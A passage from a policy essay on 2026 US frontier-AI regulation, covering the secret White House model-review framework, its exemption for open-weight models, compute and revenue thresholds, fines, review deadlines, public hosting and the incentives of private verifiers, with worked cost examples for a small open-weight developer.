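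Outsiders knew much less. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary among the open questions. The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an official confirmed this and said there would be a meeting with industry, but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework.

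The exemption for open-weight models became public through a leak. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy as its sources.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the text. They argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest labs while everyone else had to guess. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) relays Semafor's report that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview.

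The letter did not succeed. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two judgements are not independent. Hashim and colleagues report that the framework was still unpublished in early December.

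### Who gained from the secrecy

Large closed developers gained information about the framework that they can use to design their tests and plan their launches. Companies that have not seen it must either over-prepare or risk being surprised by it. Small closed developers approaching the frontier are the most likely to lose out, because the framework could cover them but they may not have been invited. Open-weight developers were also left out, but they needed the information less if they were exempt.

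In other respects, the framework is an unlikely one for large closed firms to have sought, because it burdens them and spares their open-weight competitors. The closed firms took part in the preview, but no published evidence shows that they asked the White House to exclude others or keep the text secret. The case therefore fits incumbent advantage better than regulatory capture.

The exemption could also be a success for open-model lobbying. Nvidia and its fellow signatories published their letter against premature restrictions in late July, the White House finished the framework by 1 August, and news of the exemption followed on 5 August. This timing suggests that the letter may have had an effect, particularly since some officials were pushing against an exemption. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes national security officials as alarmed by Kimi K3. But the White House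 had its own reasons for an exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues say that it wanted to avoid rules so heavy that the United States would lose the technology race to China, and that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Officials who believed both might have written the same exemption without the letter.

If lobbying did produce the exemption, the public would lose almost nothing as long as the exempted models add little risk. But exempting a model that can do serious harm would be corrosive capture, and MacCarthy's objection to the exemption would then be right. Large firms would benefit from the exemption as well as small ones. Nvidia and Microsoft, which supported the letter, are among the largest companies in the world.

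The exemption may discourage staged release, the precaution that a mandate would require. No public document explains how the framework treats a model that starts on an API and becomes available for download later. If officials count the model as closed while its developer is hosting it, the developer faces a review that it could have avoided by publishing the weights on the first day.

The most direct evidence is for unchecked official discretion. Officials withdrew two models, limited a third and wrote criteria that most developers cannot read. They could have done this without being captured by any company, but it would make capture very hard to detect. Carpenter's test compares a policy with a stated view of the public interest, which nobody can do when the policy's text is secret. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's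 model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Without published criteria, critics would struggle to prove such a charge, and an innocent administration would find it almost as hard to refute.

Some of the secrecy may be justified, because the June order relies on classified tests of hacking ability, and publishing the tests could help attackers. That reason does not obviously apply to the rules on which developers are covered or how long a review may take.

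### Official warnings about Chinese models

Officials can also influence which models people use without regulating releases. Dean Ball described how this might work in a post on X on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched K3. Ball had been an AI adviser in Trump's White House and was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

He guessed that the administration would eventually decide to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. It would not have to ban them, because agencies could spread fear, uncertainty and doubt through "soft law", or non-binding guidance. His example was a Federal Reserve bulletin saying that Chinese models might contain backdoors, or hidden ways for an outsider to control them. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote. He added that the warnings should not be so severe that large cloud companies stopped hosting the models,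 because startups would then turn to less reliable hosts.

Such a warning could work by making a company think its regulator is more likely to object. Suppose a bank saves $2 million a year by using a Chinese open model, and an objection from its regulator would cost it $50 million. If the bank puts the chance of an objection at 1% a year, the expected cost is $500,000 and it keeps the model. If a vague bulletin raises that estimate to 5%, the expected cost rises to $2.5 million and the bank switches, even though it has learned nothing about whether the model is safe.

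onusoz (2026), a blogger who reposted the whole text, mocked it as a defence of "crony capitalist cartels". Ball's wording is more ambiguous than that. He framed the idea as a prediction, but he also called it the administration's best strategy and advised on how far to take it. He thought that models like K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous, and said that he might be comfortable with their release. That makes the proposed warnings harder to defend, because on his own estimate the danger would hardly justify them.

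David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, drew a different lesson from K3 on the same day. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warned of "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". He wanted the government to address risks "in a targeted way".

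Those remarks concern approval of American models. Someone could consistently oppose licences at home and favour official warnings about Chinese models, so the two men were not directly contradicting each other. But poorly justified bulletins from every agency would be hard to reconcile with targeted action, and OpenAI, one of the firms Sacks suspects, would be among the companies that gained most.

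The government has grounds unrelated to open weights for acting against some Chinese developers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, notes that the official complaints concerned fraudulent API access and smuggled chips. A warning to banks would do little about either, but it would deter people from using models they had downloaded lawfully.

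If an agency followed Ball's suggestion without good evidence, the public would lose cheaper models and gain little safety, which would meet the part of Carpenter's test that most accusations of capture fail. Ball's post is much weaker evidence of industry intent. He worked for a company that would benefit, but he presented the idea as his own guess about the government, and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter about ten days later. His career is an example of the revolving door between government and industry. To show that the revolving door had influenced a rule, a critic would need a bulletin based on weak evidence and a record of OpenAI asking for one.

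## Design features meant to limit capture

A legislature that wanted to require a hosted stage could still write the law so that small developers pay little to comply and officials have little discretion in applying it. Most of the provisions this would take already exist in some law or bill, usually for testing or disclosure.

### Where the line falls

American frontier-AI laws set thresholds for both computing power and revenue. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Members of Congress have proposed other combinations of criteria.

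| Law or bill | Lightest duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Also over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Over 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue | Also over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
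| FRONTIER Act, top tier | – | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over three years |

Obernolte and Trahan wrote the Great American AI Act before the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft, unlike the state laws, set a revenue minimum even for its lightest duties. ArcaMax reports that the threshold for large developers was $500 million. By July the sponsors had dropped the minimum for the lightest duties, so a startup with no sales would become a frontier developer once it began a large enough training run. Hashim and colleagues compare the December bills by who tests models and who can block them, but give no coverage figures.

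A developer can count operations before launch, so it knows early whether a compute threshold covers its model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years and fall far below the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, which makes any single model a poor target for regulation.

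Financial thresholds are better at identifying developers that can afford to comply than developers that need regulating. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties. The spending total also includes security and evaluation, so a developer just under the spending threshold could cross it by hiring more safety testers.

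A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but someone has to measure capability, and a startup may not learn that the law covers it until testing is finished. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, which Zvi reviewed clause by clause in *RTFB*, used both compute and capability thresholds. Systems would have entered a middle tier at 10²⁴ operations and moved up if they had dangerous capabilities or came near the frontier. The regulator would also have had wide freedom to write further rules. Such freedom helps a law keep up with the technology, but it gives lobbyists more decisions to influence.

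Who may change the thresholds therefore matters as much as where they start. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them every two years, publish the reasons for each decision and give 180 days' notice of any change. This protects small developers from officials who might quietly widen the law. It also means that lobbying the Under Secretary could only narrow the law, because raising the thresholds would exempt companies, while only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model that needed less computing. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and can designate a model that falls below it.

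The July definition adds the computing used in the original training run to whatever a developer later uses for fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a startup that downloads someone else's very large model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars may itself count as a frontier developer. Congress could avoid this by counting only the operations the company itself carried out, but that would also exempt people who fine-tune a model to make it more dangerous.

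### Flat fines and the openness model

In the July bill, a developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report with every new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, and each further day counts as another violation. Twelve days at the maximum would cost $12 million, which is a year's revenue for a company that sells $12 million of services and 0.024% of revenue for one that sells $50 billion. A flat maximum therefore acts like a fixed cost, even if courts rarely impose it, because investors have to allow for it.

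*On the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI model and another fine-tunes it for a particular task. A regulator sets how open the AI model must be to count as open-source and the penalty for falling short. The paper finds that the AI model's initial performance determines whether raising the penalty or raising the openness threshold does more to change the creator's release decision. A single combination of penalty and threshold will therefore not suit both weak and strong models.

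A company will open its model to avoid a fine only if the fine is larger than the profit it would give up by opening. Suppose a company with a leading model would lose $500 million by opening it, and a company with a modest model would lose $5 million. With a $10 million fine, only the second company would open its model. Raising the threshold for openness, for example by requiring training data as well as weights, makes openness more expensive for both, and some developers will stop trying to qualify.

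A staged-release mandate would instead punish a developer for publishing weights too early, but a fixed fine would still deter small firms more than large ones. A $10 million fine would make a startup comply, while a very large company that wanted to undercut its competitors with a free model could pay it as a business expense. Legislators could tie the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does, but a startup living on investors' money has hardly any revenue. Setting the maximum at the higher of a share of revenue and a share of the training budget would cover both kinds of firm. Qiu and colleagues include only one creator of general-purpose models, so their results cannot show whether such a rule would shift market share between rival developers.

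### Paying for the stage

Public hosting most directly answers the complaint that a mandate forces developers to run servers. A government-funded or non-profit host would run the model for the required period, and the statute would treat that as compliance. No American frontier-AI law offers this. SB 53 comes nearest because it set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though the cluster is meant for research and wider access to computing rather than compliance.

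The costs are small by the standards of frontier AI. Hosting 20 models a year, each on 32 GPUs for 90 days, would cost about $3.8 million at the October rental price from the earlier hosting example. A shared monitoring post staffed all year would add $1.5 million. The total, about $5.3 million, is roughly a third of CAISI's budget.

A public host would face obstacles besides funding. The July definition of deployment excludes copies that a developer hands over mainly for development or evaluation. That exclusion would cover a government tester but probably not a public host that served ordinary customers. The host would also have to choose among applicants when its machines were full, which would give officials a new favour to hand out. It might also depend on large companies. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing time, has relied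 partly on contributions from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and other firms.

Subsidies can also benefit companies they were not meant to help. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues model an established developer, a new competitor and a business that deploys their technology. They find that the established developer can absorb an entire adoption subsidy by changing its price and its degree of openness. A grant that small developers had to spend at Amazon or Google would carry a similar risk, which is an argument for buying the hosting centrally and making providers bid for it.

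Fee waivers are easier to administer. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, but it can waive the fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees. The July FRONTIER Act would go further and charge registration fees only to large developers. But an agency funded by a few large companies may come to regard them as its customers.

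Government testing could spare a startup the cost of hiring evaluators. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The Great American AI Act would have set up a voluntary testing programme and shared facilities for automated evaluations and security checks. But free testing helps only if testers are available. If they start with the best-known models, a small developer would avoid the fee but have to wait for its test.

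### Deadlines

A review deadline is meant to keep models from waiting indefinitely in a queue. The agency gets a fixed number of days, after which the developer may release the model whether or not anyone has tested it. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, for example, CAISI could not delay a release past a deadline. Critics object that an understaffed reviewer will then check nothing.

A deadline for testing would prevent long delays, but it could also let models be released untested. Suppose an agency can test six models a month and developers submit ten. Without a deadline, the backlog grows by four models a month. After a year, 48 models are waiting and a new submission has to wait eight months. If a model's value halves every six months, it loses about 60% of its value in that time. With a 30-day deadline, no model waits longer than a month, but four in every ten are released untested. The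 agency would have to choose which four, and a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its riskiest model in a busy month.

Drug regulation suggests that deadlines affect the quality of reviews as well as their number. Since 1992 the FDA has worked to target dates in return for fees from drug companies. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reports that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff challenged some of the data. If the pattern is real, reviewers who are short of time approve some drugs that they would otherwise have examined for longer.

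Legislators could make the deadline depend on what the agency finds. A model that passed a quick screen could leave its developer's servers after 30 days, while one that failed would stay there for another 60, provided the agency gave written reasons. That would direct scarce testers to the models that most need them. It would also give the agency a reason to fail borderline models to gain time, so the law would need to let developers contest the result.

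Failing to finish a review before the deadline is more serious for open weights than for API access, because weights can't be recalled once they are released. Regulators could be given more time to review open-weight releases, but this would restore some of the delay that open developers most dislike.

### An exit for models that add little risk

A hosted stage does not benefit the public if people can already download an equally dangerous model. An exemption based on marginal risk would let a developer prove this and publish at once, which would address both the argument about delay and the objection that a mandate applies whatever the facts of the case. Under a similar provision in the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject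 that argument.

OpenAI made such a comparison voluntarily before it released GPT-OSS in 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as harmful as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the model might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. The test is a reasonable template, though a startup would not have the strong in-house models and specialists that OpenAI could draw on.

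The July FRONTIER Act offers developers only a partial exit. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, but only if the information comes "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not another foundation model, such as Kimi K3. The exclusion also does not cover a model that is dangerous because of what it does, such as carrying out a cyberattack with little human oversight.

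Letting developers cite existing models would make the exit much more useful to open-weight companies, but it would also let the accepted level of danger rise with each release. If each release may be 5% more dangerous than the last, 14 releases roughly double the danger without anyone breaking the rule. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to keep the baseline fixed until it decided that society had adapted. A foreign developer could still move the baseline in practice, because once a Chinese company had published a dangerous model, American companies could fairly say that their own versions added little danger.

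Who can use the exit from staged release depends partly on how applicants must prove that a model qualifies. If every applicant has to commission its own comparison, large companies will use the exit most. An agency could instead publish a list of reference models with their scores on a standard set of tests, including tests on altered weights. A small developer could then run the same tests and attach the results to its application.

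The tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary* applies similar reasoning to every release, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. A regulator might allow immediate publication for one model, require a short hosted stage for another and keep a third on its developer's servers until safeguards improved. This would spare harmless models unnecessary delay more reliably than a stage of uniform length. But more tiers would mean more boundaries to argue over, and companies with experienced lawyers and testers will be better at arguing.

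A different proposal would reward openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) responds to the leading AI companies' request that Congress give them a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. Any company that used the safe harbour would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

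A bill that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July would let AI companies coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, after giving written notice, if their only purpose was to reduce security risks. Antitrust law normally prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and an exemption could help large firms. The notice requirement is worthwhile because it makes such an agreement easier to challenge, but a regulator may struggle to tell a safety delay from a commercial one.

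The trade could still disappoint open developers. A company might satisfy the schedule with a model too old for anyone to want, unless the law defined "capable" relative to current models. Regular free releases from OpenAI or Google would compete with small open-weight startups as well as Chinese developers. The Manhattan Institute expects competition among hosts to push prices towards the cost of computing, which would help customers but leave young developers unable to charge much. The companies could also decline the safe harbour and keep all their models closed.

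### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

The features so far reduce the burden on small developers, while others are meant to restrain the officials who run the scheme. The simplest of these is published criteria. The White House framework lacked them, and outsiders still could not tell what it covered when Conner wrote about it in October. Published criteria let a startup plan and a court check what officials did, but the criteria themselves can still be bad. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer's safety framework to draw on widely accepted industry approaches and best practices, so even a fully public text could make closed companies' habits the standard.

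More than a dozen groups, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, might object to that provision. In their 16 September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, not AI companies, and for compulsory audits by independent bodies.

 

Appeals matter most where the government can stop a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill describes unusually detailed limits on emergency orders. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could challenge it in a federal court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, which would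 make it harder to repeat the improvised export controls of June 2026.

These limits would still leave a startup exposed. If a model's value halves every six months, a 45-day delay followed by another 90 days would erase about 41% of it. A company with one product might close before the court ruled, while a large firm could afford to fight the order on principle. For open weights, an order issued after publication might also come too late to reduce the danger, which gives officials an incentive to act earlier on thin evidence.

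Expiry dates can apply to whole provisions as well as to orders. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years, after which Congress would have had to decide again. The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to regulate from the start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing it as "a floor – not a ceiling". This would prevent companies from using a weak federal law to cancel stronger state ones. But it would also create duplicate work, which large compliance departments handle more easily. States already set different deadlines for reporting incidents, with California allowing 15 days and New York and Illinois 72 hours.

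Limits on moves between an agency and the industry it regulates are meant to reduce influence that builds slowly. Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, and permanently bars former staff from representing others on specific matters they handled, but it does not stop them from taking jobs in the industry. A two-year ban on joining a regulated developer would close that gap. However, people who can test frontier models mostly come from the companies that build them, and many would refuse a public job that later kept them from working in their own field. The agency might then depend even more on what companies told it.

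Open developers could also have seats on the body that sets the rules. The EU's AI Act provides for an advisory forum whose balanced membership includes startups and smaller companies. Such seats would bring in people who know how a hosting duty affects a company without servers. But Meta and Nvidia also publish weights, and either could fill an "open developer" seat without sharing a small firm's problems. Reserving some seats for smaller companies would prevent them from being left out, though they could still be outvoted if they held only a minority of seats.

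The strongest institutional proposal takes release decisions away from both companies and ordinary government departments. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues suggested a voluntary version in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), in which a review board would help decide which researchers get access to a model and on what terms. In 2023, Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office published a framework that called for an independent oversight body that would license developers of sophisticated models and could audit them. A board with fixed terms and published votes would be harder for one company or one president to steer. Its independence may be fragile, though, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. A board that had to approve every release would also be a licensing authority, so developers would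 have to queue for approval.

### Government testers or private verifiers

Of the December bills, the SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on private ones. The theory behind private evaluation comes largely from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. They therefore propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators and require developers to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

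Ball's 2025 framework for private governance is voluntary. A government-authorised private body would certify developers that chose to join, which would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection may matter most to open-weight developers, who cannot control what users do, but only if open models can meet the certifier's standards. Otherwise, only closed firms would get the protection.

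Private verifiers can pay better salaries than an agency and are less exposed to a hostile White House. Their weakness is that the companies they judge also pay them. A small model shows why that could be serious in frontier AI. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients who pay equal fees, and finds that one of them is unsafe. If it reports the problem, it loses that client and keeps *n* − 1. If it stays silent, it keeps all *n* unless someone finds out, which happens with probability *q* and costs it its licence. Silence pays when

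(1 − *q*)*n* > *n* − 1, or *q* < 1/*n*.

A verifier with ten clients behaves honestly if the chance of discovery is above 10%, but one with two clients does so only if the chance is above 50%. The July FRONTIER Act would require only companies in the top tier to hire a verifier. Few companies meet both of that tier's thresholds, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so each client would matter a great deal to a verifier.

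The bill would require verifiers to show independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not get it softened first. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and could look for lenient ones.

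An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this last point matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central pool and checked a sample of their readings. The auditors became far less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy for AI audits, but checking the auditors' results would be harder, because judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is less simple than measuring smoke.

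Government testers don't depend on clients, but budgets, political superiors and future careers can still influence them, so they are not clearly safer from capture than private verifiers. A combination looks better than either alone. The agency would assign private verifiers to test against public standards and pay them from a levy on large developers, while a small government team repeated some of the tests. Small developers would be exempt from the levy, and no company could choose its own verifier.

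### One company under the rule

An imaginary American company with 60 employees publishes open-weight models and earns $12 million a year. It has spent $250 million on AI over three years, including $100 million on a new model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Publishing the weights immediately would be worth $20 million to the company. In this example, Congress has passed a law requiring a 90-day hosted stage for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

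Without relief, the company must rent 32 GPUs and spend the $1 million assumed earlier on staff, tests and legal work. A public host could take over the GPUs and the $375,000 monitoring post, and free government tests might save another $425,000. The company would then still have to spend $200,000 on lawyers and its own time. The table leaves out income from hosting and assumes that the model's value halves every six months.

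| Version of the law | Hosting, staff, tests and legal work | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | $1.19 million | $5.86 million | $7.05 million |
| Public host and free testing | $0.20 million | $5.86 million | $6.06 million |
| Public host, free testing and an exit after 30 days | $0.20 million | $2.18 million | $2.38 million |

Support with hosting and testing removes only 14% of the total. The early exit removes much more, but a company qualifies only if its model adds little to what people can already download. The exit may not apply to a model that is better than every other open one, which is presumably what the company set out to build.

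The company's small size spares it some other duties. Its revenue is far below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, and under the July FRONTIER Act it would not have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit, pay a registration fee or use a licensed verifier. It would still have to write two transparency reports, because releasing weights after a hosted launch can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new report. A competitor that published its weights on the first day would write only one.

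Its duties would also continue after publication. The July bill counts both unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model as critical safety incidents. Users often strip the safeguards from open models soon after release. If the company's licence forbids this, each case it hears about might count as an unauthorised modification that it must report within 72 hours. Congress could exclude weights that a developer has deliberately published, but then officials might not hear about the altered copies that most concern them.

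If the company spent $800 million on its next model within the same three years, its AI spending would pass $1 billion, and sales of $17 million a year would take its three-year revenue past $50 million. It would then have 90 days to publish a safety framework, commission an independent audit and register with the government.
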